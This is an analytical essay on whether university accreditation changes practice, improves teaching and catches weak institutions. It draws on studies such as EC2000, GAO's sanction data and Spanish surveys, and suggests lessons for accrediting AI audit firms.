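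University planning provides a clearer example. The funding council required plans for areas such as buildings and staffing. Some universities wrote one plan for the council and kept another for their own use, which is a plain case of policy-practice decoupling. Staff thought the council wanted a uniform, tick-box format. The council replied that it prescribed no format and would have accepted the internal plans.

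This kind of guesswork may be common, because an institution that depends on a favourable verdict has good reason to do more than it needs to. Salto (2018), in *Quality assurance through accreditation*, studied how Argentine universities responded to accreditation and found that central administrations went beyond what the rules required, while the degree programmes, the accreditor's main target, complied with some demands and resisted others. A central office loses little by asking for another document, since someone else has to write it, and the office may be blamed if the university fails.

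An accreditor could easily mistake the central office for the whole university. *The impact of regulation on management control* (2015) draws on participant observation in three universities, where the researchers took part in the work they were studying. It distinguishes between experts in the logic of accreditation, users of it, agnostics and sceptics. It also separates adapting general requirements to local conditions from carrying them out. Complying took some creativity, because somebody had to decide what a vague standard meant in a particular university.

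An AI audit firm will probably divide in a similar way. Its accreditation expert will write the manual and may do most of the talking to visiting assessors, while the people who test AI systems may think little of the manual or never open it. An assessor who wants to know how the firm works would learn more from a randomly chosen tester than from the accreditation expert.

### How templates spread

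*Translating quality criteria in university accreditation* (Degn, Madsen and Brøgger, 2023) compared Danish universities' self-assessment reports with national and international guidelines. The universities took their vocabulary mainly from the national guidelines, but they edited some of the ideas about quality, left out others and emphasized the ones that suited them. Two universities can therefore use the same headings and the regulator's terms and still describe themselves differently.

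The Florida Board of Governors compared six American accreditors and found that their standards were broadly similar and covered the same main topics, from governance to libraries. Few accreditors set specific thresholds for student performance or attach consequences to missing them, according to Ithaka S+R's *Regional Accreditation Standards*. If a standard covers how a university monitors its results but not how good those results must be, the natural response is to describe the monitoring, and a university can copy another's description much more easily than it can match another's graduation rate.

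Reviewers can take what they learn back to their own universities. A professor who has spent several days on a visiting team has read another university's self-study and heard which parts the other reviewers liked. When her own university is reviewed, she is an obvious person to ask. About 7,000 volunteers serve the main American accreditors, so this knowledge probably spreads widely without anyone organising it. Florida's universities valued being able to share it, and their accreditation officers told the Board of Governors that having the same accreditor brought "a beneficial synergy".

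Consultants sell knowledge of how to pass. The Vanderbilt study includes outside consultants and writers in the costs of accreditation, and Florida's universities also pay for consultants. A consultant who has helped ten clients pass has good reason to give the eleventh a similar report. A university that can't afford consultants can often find successful self-studies online and follow their structure.

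In *Thoughts on academic life (8)- The Accreditation Trap*, Saka describes the paperwork that accreditation requires of ordinary academics, including CVs in prescribed formats, meeting minutes, and tables that match each course's objectives to those of the degree. He expects outside reviewers to read the documents once and file them. This is one frustrated academic's account. Some of the documents describe things his department had done for years without writing them down, so they may waste his time but would at least be accurate.

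### When a template helps

Templates are most useful to institutions that would do worse without them. One administrator in a Philippine study said their institution, applying for the first time, "did not know where to begin". A template sets a minimum standard for such an applicant by listing what a competent university normally has, such as a way to handle complaints or a record of who teaches what. Similarly, a new AI audit firm with no written procedure for recording failed tests would be better off copying a decent one than inventing its own.

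A fixed format also makes gaps easier to see. A blank cell stands out in a table that every applicant has to fill in, whereas a skilful writer can leave an awkward subject out of an essay. Keeping the format the same from year to year also saves work. Campbell and Boxall found that English universities spent a good deal of effort reworking their data because the national statistics agency kept changing what it asked for.

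Filling in a template occasionally reveals something nobody knew. *Engaging Skeptical Faculty in Accreditation* (2026), an article for AACSB, which accredits business schools, describes a school that mapped the skills covered by each part of a degree. The school found that three modules tested the same skill, so students were repeating themselves.

This worked because the map, unlike a general commitment to improvement, could have shown a different result. Even a good template may be a nuisance for strong institutions, since it takes time and they learn little from it. An accreditor could keep the minimum standard and reduce this burden by asking every institution for a short set of comparable facts and leaving the rest of the format open.

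### The rush before a visit

A university can go years without a full review. Delosa (2026), in *Accreditation, Student Outcomes, Continuous Quality Improvement Mechanisms*, argues that activity peaks around reviews and then fades, a pattern she calls episodic compliance. She also describes "cosmetic adaptations", which look like reform but don't change the substance.

Delosa, a vice-president at a Philippine college, screened 916 studies from around the world, reviewed those that met her criteria, and checked the resulting model against answers from four administrators. The review is better evidence that the pattern exists than of how often it occurs. It also found that universities benefited by setting up permanent quality offices, revising out-of-date courses and filling gaps in what they taught. A permanent office should smooth out the peaks in activity, although it is also a permanent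 cost. One of the four administrators reported that the institution had carried out its planned improvements but struggled to document and evaluate them, which is the reverse of what sceptics worry about.

University staff in England told Campbell and Boxall that they worked excessive hours before quality assessments. The Vanderbilt researchers apparently expected something similar, because they asked separately about ordinary years and the years before a review, then averaged the cost over a decade. People work harder before any deadline, so the extra work proves little by itself. It becomes a problem when the accreditor treats that level of effort as normal. If a university studies its exam results carefully only in the year before a visit that comes every ten years, the visitors will see careful work that the university doesn't do in the other nine.

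Universities rehearse for accreditation by holding mock visits at which colleagues play the reviewers. England made rehearsal official in the early 2000s. Before its new audits began in full, universities went through "developmental engagements", preparatory reviews that cost them about £12,000 each. A rehearsal can reveal real faults while there is still time to fix them, but it can also teach staff which answers to give. An accreditor can't easily tell from the visit itself whether a university fixed its faults or coached its staff, but it can ask to see what the university changed after the rehearsal, and when.

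AI auditors have less time to let their practices slip between reviews, because ANAB checks them every year and Singapore's accreditation lasts only a year. Such frequent reviews could help auditors maintain good practices, but they could also leave a small firm always preparing for a review or recovering from one.

### Resented work and displaced work

In an article for the accreditor AACSB, Soheil Davari and Vasile Alecsandru Strat respond to academics' complaints about accreditation. They argue that most academics who seem to resist it don't understand its value to their work. In their account, nobody trained these academics for accreditation and the language puts them off, but they become more willing when the conversation turns to whether students are learning what the school intends. Both work at business schools, and Davari directs accreditation at his, so they have seen a good deal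 of resistance, though from the side of those promoting accreditation.

Their examples also point to other causes. Academics can spend weeks on curriculum maps and data and never hear what anyone did with them. Promotion committees reward research and almost ignore accreditation. An academic who resents the work under these conditions may understand it perfectly. Training would help with the jargon, but it wouldn't make anybody use the data academics collect.

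How much people resent a task is poor evidence of what it displaces, because someone may hate an hour of form-filling that only replaced a pointless meeting and enjoy a week of committee work that took time from teaching. To show displacement, researchers would need to know what people stopped doing to make time for the task.

Moats comes closest. At the smaller college she studied, the committees broke up after two key members left, and one man took over the report. In the year before the visit, the college put his main duties on hold or gave them to other people. The report displaced his usual work, but he was the only administrator directly affected. Her figures do not show whether the colleagues who took on his duties had less time for students.

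Other evidence on what the paperwork displaces is mixed. Staff told Campbell and Boxall that they worked longer hours to fit the paperwork around teaching and research, so at first it probably reduced their free time more than the time they gave students. Where central offices took over the work, the university paid for salaries with money it would have spent on something else. Sometimes teaching and research displace the paperwork instead. Davari and Strat observe that busy academics may answer accreditation requests superficially or ignore them. The accreditor then gets worse documents and may conclude that the university needs to supply more of them.

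Delosa calls the administrative burden a "zero-sum trade-off" with a university's core work, but she supports this mainly with studies of workload and stress. None of these studies tracked teaching hours before, during and after a review. There is good evidence that accreditation dominates some people's work for a while, and fairly good evidence that many others resent it. The evidence does not establish that universities as a whole teach less because of it.

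PA found in 2000 that universities kept no systematic record of these costs, so they may never settle the matter. Audit firms that bill by the hour already record how long each person spends on each client. An accreditor could compare the hours a firm spent on testing in the year before it applied and the year after, and see whether producing the new documents had reduced testing, profit or the staff's free time.

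## Whether teaching and learning change

In the United States, it is nearly impossible to tell whether accreditation improves teaching by comparing universities that have it with universities that don't. Few can do without federal student aid, which requires accreditation, and those that can are unusual in other ways too. Researchers have instead studied changes in accreditors' requirements. When accreditors began to track student outcomes more closely, students did slightly better for a while. When the accreditor of engineering degrees rewrote its criteria, graduates reported much larger gains, but most of the evidence is what people said about their own abilities.

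### When accreditors start watching results

Over the past decade, most of the large American accreditors have begun to use graduation rates and similar figures more systematically. Childress, Pisacreta and Ward (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Data-Driven Accreditor Practices on Student Outcomes*, a study for Ithaka S+R, examined whether students did better afterwards. They took the seven accreditors that used to divide the country by region and recorded when each first adopted any of four practices:

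- a public dashboard of student outcomes at the institutions it accredits
- a public report on those outcomes
- a policy of comparing each institution with similar ones during reviews
- an internal dashboard for its own staff and reviewers

Their method, difference-in-differences, compares changes instead of levels. Suppose the share of students who return for another year rises by 2 percentage points at universities whose accreditor has just adopted a dashboard, and by 1.5 points over the same years at universities whose accreditor hasn't. The dashboard's estimated effect is the difference, 0.5 points. Childress and colleagues also adjusted for enrolment, endowment, the share of low-income students and local unemployment, among other things. Their data run from 2013–14 to 2022–23. They excluded institutions under the Higher Learning Commission, which has used internal dashboards since 2010,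 because the data include no earlier period for comparison.

The method works only if both groups would otherwise have followed parallel trends. That probably isn't true for one of the headline results, the fall in student loan defaults at four-year institutions. The share of borrowers who defaulted fell by an extra 0.4 percentage points, but default rates there were already on a different path before the accreditors acted. The same problem affects a drop in the number of qualifications that two-year colleges awarded.

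The table shows the outcomes that passed this check. Childress and colleagues used their main method and two alternatives that economists designed for policies that start at different times in different places. The figures are percentage points, with 95% margins of error calculated from the published standard errors.

| Outcome | Main method | Gardner's method | De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfoeuille's method |
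|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time students who return, four-year institutions | 0.5 ± 0.4 | 0.5 ± 0.6 | 0.6 ± 0.8 |
| Graduation rate, four-year institutions | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 1.1 ± 0.5 | 0.2 ± 0.6 |
| Full-time students who return, two-year colleges | 0.6 ± 0.8 | 1.1 ± 1.0 | 1.1 ± 1.0 |
| Graduation rate, two-year colleges | 0.7 ± 0.7 | 0.3 ± 1.1 | 0.0 ± 1.1 |

None of the estimates is negative, which is mildly encouraging. But no outcome improved by more than the margin of error under all three methods, and even the higher estimates are small. An increase of half a percentage point in the share of students who return amounts to about 30 students at a four-year institution of average size.

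The true margins are probably wider, because the calculation treats each institution as a separate piece of evidence even though only five accreditors adopted a practice during the period. Three of them did so in 2020 or 2021, when the pandemic was disrupting universities more in some regions than in others. One of the adoption dates is also doubtful. Childress and colleagues write that the accreditor for the American South has used internal dashboards since 2018, but their analysis counts its adoption from 2021.

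Any gains seem to have faded. At four-year institutions, the share of students who returned rose by about 0.75 points right after adoption, then fell by about 0.2 points a year, which would erase the gain in under four years. The graduation rate at two-year colleges rose by 1.65 points, then fell by about 0.65 points a year. Accreditors that adopted several practices saw no larger gains than those that adopted one.

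Childress and colleagues suggest that the practices may have become routine, or that some were symbolic from the start. They recorded whether a dashboard existed, not whether reviewers used it. Ithaka S+R's *Improving Oversight in Higher Education* (2026) reports that accreditors' expectations about how universities should act on such figures are also uneven.

### The best favourable case: engineering degrees

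In the 1990s, employers complained to ABET, the accreditor of engineering degrees, that graduates lacked skills industry needed. Engineering departments complained that ABET's detailed curriculum rules stopped them from designing better courses. ABET responded with Engineering Criteria 2000 (EC2000), which its board approved in 1996. These criteria moved the emphasis from what departments taught to 11 things graduates should be able to do, such as design a solution to an engineering problem, work in a team and understand their ethical obligations. Each programme also had to set its own objectives, measure whether students were meeting them, and use the results to improve.

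ABET then paid outside researchers to find out whether the change had worked, which is unusual for an accreditor. The researchers, at Pennsylvania State University, started in 2002 with additional money from the National Science Foundation. *Engineering Change* (Lattuca, Terenzini and Volkwein, 2006), which ABET published, gives the overall results. *Measuring the Impact of Professional Accreditation on Student Experiences and Learning Outcomes* (Volkwein, Lattuca and colleagues, 2007) describes the surveys in detail and compares programmes that ABET had reviewed at different times.

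The sample covered 203 engineering programmes at 40 institutions. The researchers surveyed students about to graduate in 2004 and people who graduated from the same institutions in 1994, before EC2000. They received usable answers from 4,330 of the students (36%), 5,336 of the earlier graduates (34%), 1,243 academics (42%) and 147 heads of programmes.

The staff reported large changes in teaching. At least three-quarters of the programme heads said their programmes put more emphasis on teamwork, communication, design and modern engineering tools. Between half and two-thirds of the academics had increased their use of active methods, such as group work and design projects, in a course they taught regularly. Nearly 90% of academics put some effort into assessing what students had learned, and nearly 70% thought the amount was about right. These responses are much more positive than most accounts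 of accreditation paperwork, perhaps because the assessments concerned the academics' own students.

The 2004 graduates also reported more group work, more contact with their teachers and more design competitions than the 1994 graduates had, although most of these differences were small.

Volkwein and colleagues measured learning by having the 1994 and 2004 graduates rate their own abilities at graduation on a five-point scale, from no ability to high ability. They combined 36 questions into nine areas of skill and adjusted for differences in the students' backgrounds, including their school grades and test scores. The 2004 graduates rated themselves higher in all nine areas, by an average of 0.36 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, this puts the average 2004 graduate above about 64% of the 1994 graduates.

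| Skill | Difference, in standard deviations | Share of 1994 graduates whom the average 2004 graduate exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness of societal and global issues | 0.80 | 79% |
| Applying engineering skills | 0.47 | 68% |
| Working in groups | 0.47 | 68% |
| Ethics and professionalism | 0.46 | 68% |
| Applying mathematics and science | 0.07 | 53% |

At least in the graduates' own opinion, time spent on teamwork and ethics had not been taken from mathematics, which was a common worry (see the last row). Employers, surveyed separately, also considered the 2004 graduates better prepared on several of the EC2000 skills, according to Lattuca and colleagues.

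### How much of the improvement was real

The 1994 graduates answered the survey in 2004, so they had to remember how good they had been ten years earlier. After a decade of work, engineers have learned what they couldn't do when they graduated, which students about to graduate have yet to find out. This alone could make the younger group look better.

Volkwein and colleagues defend self-ratings by citing research in which the ratings correlated at 0.5 to 0.9 with grades and test scores. That is good evidence that strong students tend to rate themselves above weak ones, but it doesn't show that two groups ten years apart in age use the scale the same way.

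The mathematics result is a better defence. If experience made engineers harsher about everything, they would have marked down their younger selves' mathematics too, but the gap there is tiny. Still, ten years of work might well be more humbling about teamwork and ethics than about calculus. The differences were also mostly small when the survey asked how often something had happened, such as working with classmates, and larger when it asked people to judge their own ability. Memories of events can be wrong too, but a change of standards is less likely to affect them.

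Even if the improvement was real, EC2000 may not have caused it. The largest gain was in awareness of global and societal issues, during a decade when students gained access to the internet. The National Science Foundation also paid ten groups of universities to reform engineering education during the 1990s. Volkwein and colleagues call EC2000 one important driver among several.

The survey offered a chance to separate the effect of EC2000 from other influences. Programmes due for review between 1998 and 2000 could choose the old criteria and put off an EC2000 review for six years, and 48 in the sample did so. ABET had not yet reviewed these programmes under the new criteria when the survey took place. If the reviews were driving the improvement, these programmes should have been behind the others.

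The groups did not differ significantly on 14 of 15 measures of change in the programmes, and on the remaining one the programmes that had deferred did better. On students' experiences and skills, 45 of 51 comparisons showed no significant difference, and the other six split evenly. Yet the programmes that later deferred had scored lowest on 14 of 17 measures in 1994, and by 2004 they had gained the most on 13 of them.

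Volkwein and colleagues conclude that these programmes knew they were behind, gave themselves more time before the review, and used it to catch up. This is plausible, and if it is right, the prospect of a review led to as much improvement as the review itself. That would support the argument that accreditors can keep standards up without catching many offenders. But the pattern would look much the same if EC2000 had done nothing and employers, grants and new technology had improved every programme. Programmes that start lower also have more room to improve. Comparison with programmes that never expected an EC2000 review would have shown which explanation was right, but ABET accredited 96% of American engineering programmes, so there were very few to compare.

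EC2000 remains good evidence that practice can follow a change in accreditation criteria. Programme heads had reasons to tell ABET's researchers what ABET wanted to hear, but students had fewer, and their accounts of what happened in class agree with those of the staff. The evidence that graduates became better engineers is weaker, and the evidence that accreditation caused any improvement is weaker still.

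Engineering programmes became more alike between 1994 and 2004, mostly because the weaker ones improved. Sceptics fear that accreditation makes organisations alike, but this convergence left students choosing between programmes better off.

### When the documents get ahead of the teaching

Case studies can show how practice fails to follow the documents, but not how often. *Always a Bridesmaid, Never a Bride* (Iman, 2019) examines the business school at Universitas Gadjah Mada in Indonesia, where Iman worked in the quality assurance unit. The school joined AACSB in March 2006 and gained accreditation in May 2014, after training workshops, visits from mentors, three annual progress reports and a mock review about six weeks before the real one.

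According to Iman, the school had little internal drive to change, and pursuing accreditation gave it some. But most of its academics were civil servants, whom it could hardly dismiss for poor work. The government also imposed a rigid national curriculum and regulated the school's budget, which kept salaries below those of its competitors abroad. As staff realised that the school couldn't change these conditions, they began to reinterpret what they already did to fit AACSB's standards. Managers pressed academics to perform better without changing the structures that held them back, and junior academics did much of the administrative work.

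Iman suspects that maintaining accreditation changed from a way to improve the school into "a means to entertain external recognition and legitimacy". He allows that both aims may have been there from the start, and stresses that nobody broke the rules. His paper is a work in progress about one school and relies partly on his own impressions. Still, people who run quality assurance rarely publish criticism of how it works at their own institution, and he had more to lose than to gain by doing so.

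The evidence from Chinese universities is similar but less detailed. *The move to quality assurance in Chinese higher education* (Huang, Adamson and Lee, 2014) compared two contrasting institutions under the government's evaluation of undergraduate teaching. The evaluation partly achieved its aims, and the tension between policy and practice depended in part on each institution's circumstances. Interviews with 23 staff at a regional university that had recently gone through a newer round of reviews showed that the university had responded with flexible strategies of its own. The interviews help explain why universities do this, but they can't show whether students learned less as a result.

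In Turkey, a university applying for accreditation scores itself, and outside reviewers then score it on the same scale, from 1 for no activity to 5 for an exemplary system. *Beyond Symbolic Compliance* (Genç Tetik, 2025), a study of 24 documents, compares the two sets of scores at eight public universities, four with full accreditation and four with conditional accreditation. The comparison covers six aspects of management, such as leadership and the involvement of students and outsiders, which gives 48 pairs of scores. The reviewers' score was lower in 21 pairs and the same in the other 27.

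On average, the fully accredited universities overrated themselves by 0.37 points and the conditionally accredited ones by 0.63. Word counts would have been a poor way to judge one conditionally accredited university, which overrated itself by 1.3 points even though its strategic plan mentioned quality, accreditation and related ideas more often than some fully accredited universities' plans.

Genç Tetik's main conclusion favours accreditation. She found that the fully accredited universities had more coherent systems for connecting their plans with their quality checks and ranked higher internationally. But better universities may find both easier, and eight universities are too few to say much about rankings. The reviewers' lower scores suggest that they didn't simply accept the self-assessments, contrary to what Meyer and Rowan would expect. But nobody in the study observed any teaching,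 so it can show that the reviewers were stricter than the universities, not that they were right.

### What students see

Martínez-Zarzuelo, Rodríguez-Mantilla and García-Domingo (2024), in *Evaluación del Impacto de los Sistemas de Acreditación de Educación Superior*, surveyed 1,858 people at 13 Spanish universities who had all worked or studied there for at least four years. Respondents rated how much accreditation had contributed to each of 20 possible improvements in teaching and learning, on a scale from 0 to 4. The total averaged 35.6 out of 80, which the researchers describe as a medium-low impact.

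Managers and teachers gave higher ratings than students did, especially on course guides, which staff write themselves to describe what each course covers. The gap was widest on whether accreditation had led to yearly revision of the guides, and almost as wide on whether the guides defined what students should learn. Staff and students broadly agreed on equipment and teaching materials. Staff bias doesn't explain all of the gap on the guides, because a student who takes a course once can't know whether last year's guide was different.

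Two of the lowest ratings were for better methods of assessing what students had learned and for coordination between teachers to avoid repeating material, both of which an accreditor would presumably like to improve. The highest was for the use of technology in class, which would have spread without any accreditor. This casts doubt on all the ratings, since it suggests that people credited accreditation with whatever had improved.

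Student Voice AI's *Spanish students report limited perceived impact from accreditation* describes another paper, on how degrees are organised and managed, in which 50.9% of 1,562 Spanish students rated accreditation's effect as low or very low, 35.2% as medium and 13.9% as high. Students who knew more about accreditation rated it more favourably, perhaps because they recognised its effects or because people who take an interest in it tend to approve of it. This paper and the larger survey probably draw on the same students, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence. They share two authors, and students made up 84.1% of the larger survey's sample, or about 1,562 people.

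The universities and the people in the larger survey were volunteers, and no student can compare a degree with what it would have been without accreditation. A low rating may mean that accreditation did little, or that it prevented problems nobody noticed. Still, if accreditation had transformed teaching, more students would probably have noticed a change. The teachers studied in *Los procesos de acreditación de las titulaciones universitarias* (Ibáñez-López, Hernández-Pina and Monroy, 2023) found the process tedious, rigid and bureaucratic, and wanted it to concentrate on teaching and learning.

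### What engineering had that the others lacked

Staff at the Indonesian school described their work in AACSB's terms while much of it stayed the same, a clear case of policy-practice decoupling. The cause was more a lack of power to change things than a lack of honesty. The Turkish self-assessments suggest a milder version, in which universities claimed somewhat more than reviewers could confirm.

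The American dashboards are harder to classify. If accreditors published figures and reviewers ignored them, that is policy-practice decoupling on the accreditors' side. If reviewers used the figures and universities responded seriously, but any gains for students didn't last, the decoupling is between means and ends. The first problem would require more determined reviewers, and the second better ideas about what helps students graduate. Childress and colleagues can't tell which problem occurred without knowing what reviewers did with the data.

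Engineering mostly avoided the gap between policy and practice. EC2000 differed from the other reforms in several ways that may explain this:

- It named the skills that graduates should have, so a department could work out what to teach differently. A dashboard tells a university that its graduation rate is low but not what to do about it.
- It removed rules as well as adding them. Departments had asked for more freedom over their courses and got it, whereas the Indonesian school had to meet a new standard with the old restrictions still in place.
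- Employers wanted the same skills, so departments had a reason to teach them that didn't depend on ABET.
- Departments had years of warning, and those due for review early could choose to wait. The weakest had time to change their courses before anyone judged them.

EC2000 is a single success, so it can't show which of these mattered. It may also look more successful than it was, because the researchers measured it with self-ratings. Childress and colleagues used more objective outcomes, such as graduation rates. Those also depend on money, family and the local job market, so a change in accreditation has to be very effective to move them. EC2000 might have looked unimpressive by the same measure.

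For AI auditors, the engineering case supports criteria that name the faults an auditor must be able to find, such as a hiring tool that rejects qualified women, and leave the choice of method to the auditor. The Indonesian case suggests that obstacles outside auditors' control can keep their work from changing. If an accreditor requires auditors to examine training data and developers refuse to hand it over, auditors will describe what they already do as an examination of training data. To change the work, an accreditor would have to secure access to the data first, or accept a standard that auditors can meet without it.

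## Whether accreditors catch weak universities

Even if accreditation does little to improve teaching, it could still help students avoid bad universities, but only if weak universities are less likely than strong ones to keep it. American accreditors seldom impose serious sanctions. The accreditors that oversee most universities impose them mainly on weaker institutions, but so many weak ones escape sanction that accreditation is little evidence of good teaching.

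### Four and a half years of American sanctions

GAO found that accreditors issued at least 984 sanctions from October 2009 to March 2014, against 621 schools, or about 8% of those they oversaw. The sanctions included warnings, "show cause" orders (which tell a school to explain why it should keep its accreditation), probation and termination. Only 66 schools, fewer than 1% of those overseen, lost their accreditation.

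GAO then tested whether accreditors used probation and termination mainly against schools with poor student outcomes. It combined graduation, dropout and retention rates, loan defaults and similar measures into one score, and compared the weakest quarter of schools with the strongest. Across all accreditors, the weakest schools were no more likely than the strongest to receive either sanction.

This average combines two kinds of accreditor, which behaved differently. Regional accreditors oversee mostly public and non-profit institutions, including most universities. National accreditors oversee mostly for-profit schools, many of which teach a trade. The table gives the share of schools that received probation or termination.

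| Accreditor and type of school | What GAO measured | Weakest quarter | Strongest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional, public | Student outcomes | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Regional, private | Student outcomes | 4.4% | 0.0% |
| National, private | Student outcomes | 7.7% | 6.2% |
| Regional, private | Finances | 6.1% | 0.0% |
| National, private | Finances | 20.8% | 0.0% |

Regional accreditors were more than five times as likely to act against a weak public institution as against a strong one. For national accreditors, the difference in how often they acted against institutions with weak and strong student outcomes could easily be due to chance. Both kinds of accreditor clearly penalised weak finances.

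A sanction from a regional accreditor is therefore good evidence that an institution is weak, but the lack of one is little evidence that it is strong. In a group of 1,000 weak and 1,000 strong public institutions, 39 of the weak and 7 of the strong would receive a serious sanction at GAO's rates, so 85% of those sanctioned would be weak. Of the 1,954 without a serious sanction, 49% would be weak, compared with 50% of the whole group. Many institutions had no full review during the period because reviews can be ten years apart, but doubling both sanction rates to allow for this would only lower the 49% to 48%.

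Under a regional accreditor, even an institution with a graduation rate in the lowest 1% had only about a 9% chance of probation or termination. An accreditor could explain the few sanctions in the bottom quarter by saying that many of those institutions meet its minimum standard, but that explanation is less convincing for the lowest 1%.

GAO did not run this test on warnings, which went almost entirely to public and non-profit schools. Including warnings might make regional accreditors look stricter, though not necessarily more accurate.

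Schools that lost accreditation had 134 students on average, compared with 7,341 at schools that received warnings. Small schools may fail more often. However, one accreditor's representative told GAO that ending a school's accreditation can bring a strong public reaction in the area, and the reaction would presumably be stronger for a large university. An accreditor of AI auditors could face similar pressure if only a few firms could audit the largest developers.

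### Colleges in good standing that did worse

Accreditors often object that graduation rates reflect the students a college admits. Center for American Progress' *How College Accreditors Miss the Mark on Student Outcomes* (2018) describes a reply to critics in which regional accreditors argued that federal data are often unreliable and that student bodies are too diverse for a uniform standard. When GAO examined each outcome separately, it allowed for the shares of low-income, Black, Hispanic, older and part-time students, and the results did not change.

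Klasik and Hutt (2018), in *Bobbing for Bad Apples*, took a similar approach with degree-granting colleges. They predicted each college's graduation rate from its size, its type, and the income and ethnicity of its students, then compared the prediction with the actual rate. Four-year colleges that had lost accreditation or were on probation had graduation rates 12 to 13 percentage points lower than predicted, so accreditors had identified colleges that performed poorly even after accounting for the students they enrolled.

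Accreditors also took no action against many colleges that performed as poorly as those that had lost accreditation. Klasik and Hutt found that between 24% and 31% of four-year colleges in good standing did worse than the average college that had lost accreditation, depending on whether they compared graduation rates, graduation rates relative to predictions, or loan defaults. About 6% of the colleges in good standing, or roughly 151, had a lower graduation rate than any college that had lost accreditation.

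The pattern reversed at two-year colleges, where public and non-profit colleges that lost accreditation had beaten their predicted graduation rates by an average of 15 points. The official rate may be a poor measure here, because it counts students who transfer to a four-year college as dropouts, and many two-year colleges devote much of their work to preparing students to transfer. An accreditor might therefore be right to ignore it.

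These comparisons are also limited because neither study adjusted for students' school grades, which also help predict who graduates. Few colleges lost accreditation in the years Klasik and Hutt examined, and about a third of the colleges that lost it or were on probation had no graduation data. Still, the gap in graduation rates between sanctioned and approved four-year colleges is large, and many approved colleges have rates as low as those of sanctioned ones.

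Klasik and Hutt conclude that accreditors and statistics measure different kinds of quality. They may be right, but then a student who relies on accreditation needs to know which kind accreditors measure.

### Why finances count for more

GAO read the letters behind 127 probations and terminations from 2012 and found that accreditors cited finances in 75 cases and academic quality in 61. Many letters gave more than one reason. Regional accreditors cited academic quality slightly more often than finances, 14 times to 12, while national accreditors cited finances twice as often as academic quality.

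Accreditors told GAO that academic quality is hard to oversee because it has few good numerical indicators. Financial health has widely accepted indicators, and accreditors receive audited accounts every year. One national accreditor employed a full-time financial analyst and had a committee of financial experts. Among schools overseen by national accreditors, a school with one of the worst financial scores had a 43% chance of probation or termination, compared with 3% for a school with one of the best.

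This is real assurance about solvency, which matters because a college that runs out of money can leave its students with debts and no degree. But a student could easily mistake it for assurance about teaching. Accreditors of AI auditors may likewise penalise insolvency or missing insurance long before they can measure the faults an auditor misses.

More recent evidence comes from one accreditor, WSCUC, which oversees four-year institutions in the western United States and publishes its decision letters. For *What Commission Action Letters Reveal*, Childress, Pisacreta and colleagues (2026) collected the letters from 2012 to 2024 and analysed those from 2014 onwards, when new standards applied. They classed a letter as negative if it contained a sanction or a formal notice of concern.

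| Subject | Share of negative letters that cite it | Share of positive letters that cite it |
|---|---|---|
| Finances | 88% | 62% |
| Academic quality | 61% | 81% |
| Student outcomes | 42% | 60% |

WSCUC pays attention to student outcomes, but mostly by asking universities to improve them while they keep their accreditation. In 2019, for example, it renewed California State University, Los Angeles, for the maximum ten years and asked for further progress on graduation rates. The university was improving, so the decision may well have been right.

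Part of the gap between the two columns may come from how the researchers coded the letters. They recorded whatever WSCUC wanted improved in the positive letters, but in the negative ones they concentrated on standards a university was breaking or close to breaking. That makes a shorter list, so the 88% for finances is more striking. The sample leaves out universities that had lost accreditation, because WSCUC does not post their letters.

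### An analysis by a would-be rival

The founders of the Postsecondary Commission, which wanted to become an accreditor focused on what students gain economically, reached a harsher verdict in 2022. College 101's *Report on Oversight of College Academic Quality by Higher Education Accreditors* summarises their analysis of roughly 40,000 accreditor actions from 2012 to 2021. Accreditors disciplined a college for poor student outcomes or weak programmes in fewer than 3% of those actions, and the seven regional accreditors did so in 1% of theirs.

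The founders had an obvious interest in showing that existing accreditors were failing. The 3% figure also sounds worse than it is, because most of what accreditors do is routine. At the rate GAO found, they would have issued about 2,200 sanctions of all kinds in ten years, or between 5% and 6% of 40,000 actions. The figure for academic failings alone is below 3% mostly because accreditors rarely sanction anyone. Even a strict accreditor would have a low figure if most of its colleges were good.

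According to Cooper, in *Accreditors rarely enforce student outcomes standards at colleges*, 1,146 colleges had graduation rates below 40%, and accreditors disciplined 83 of them (about 7%) for quality problems in ten years. Most of the colleges disciplined over outcomes were small schools that award certificates, especially beauty schools. Cooper discloses that he once worked for College 101 as a paid consultant. He puts the total number of actions at nearly 32,000, but that figure is less certain than the general finding.

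College 101 also reports that accreditors were no more likely to discipline colleges with low graduation rates than average colleges. Like GAO's overall result, this finding pools all accreditors, so regional accreditors may target weak colleges better than it suggests.

Setting up a new accreditor may not solve the problem. In its *Comments to the Postsecondary Commission on Earnings and Outcomes*, the think tank Third Way worried that two of the Commission's proposed standards would fail to hold colleges accountable for poor outcomes.

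### Strictness depends on the accreditor

Probation can mean different things at different colleges. In *What Happens When Accreditors Sanction Colleges*, Flores (2018) compared ten accreditors between 2010 and 2015. The share of colleges that received a serious sanction ranged from 2% at two regional accreditors to 50% at one national accreditor. Some of this variation comes from differences between the colleges, since small for-profit schools have less stable finances than public universities.

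The length of sanctions differed just as much. At every regional accreditor in the comparison, more than 80% of the colleges under serious sanction were still under it a year later, compared with 6% at ACICS, a national accreditor. Probation seems to have been a long period of supervision at the regional accreditors and more like a reprimand at ACICS. Someone comparing two colleges on probation would need to know which accreditor had sanctioned each one.

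### British reviews and student ratings

Reviewers write long reports as well as verdicts, and these reports might help a student choose between two universities that both passed. Rybinski (2021) tested this in *Assessing how QAA accreditation reflects student experience* by comparing 98 reviews that the QAA carried out between 2012 and 2018 with 263,025 student ratings on Whatuni, a website for choosing a university.

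Software turned each report into numbers called text features. Rybinski then used regression, a method for estimating how one quantity varies with others, to test how these features related to student ratings. Suppose one feature is the share of sentences containing praise. If universities whose reports contain more praise also get higher ratings, the reports can help applicants choose. If those universities get lower ratings, applicants who trust the praise will tend to choose universities where students have a worse experience.

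According to Rybinski, the two English-style methods, Institutional Review (2012–14) and Higher Education Review (2014–16), misinformed readers about the student experience. Scotland's Enhancement-Led Institutional Reviews (2014–18), which focus on helping universities improve, gave sound guidance.

One explanation is that Scottish reviewers look more directly at what students notice. The University of Dundee's *Quality Enhancement and Standards Review* describes a related Scottish method for examining how a university's procedures help improve "learning, teaching and the wider student experience". Universities may also be more candid with reviewers who have come mainly to help. If so, an accreditor of AI auditors might learn more about the auditors' weaknesses from a visit that could not lead to them losing accreditation.

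The contrast is too uncertain to support a much stronger conclusion. Scotland has fewer than 20 higher education institutions, so the favourable result probably depends on a small number of reports. Software can extract many features from a text, and with only 98 reports, some features will match the ratings by chance. Scottish universities also differ from English ones in ways unrelated to reviews.

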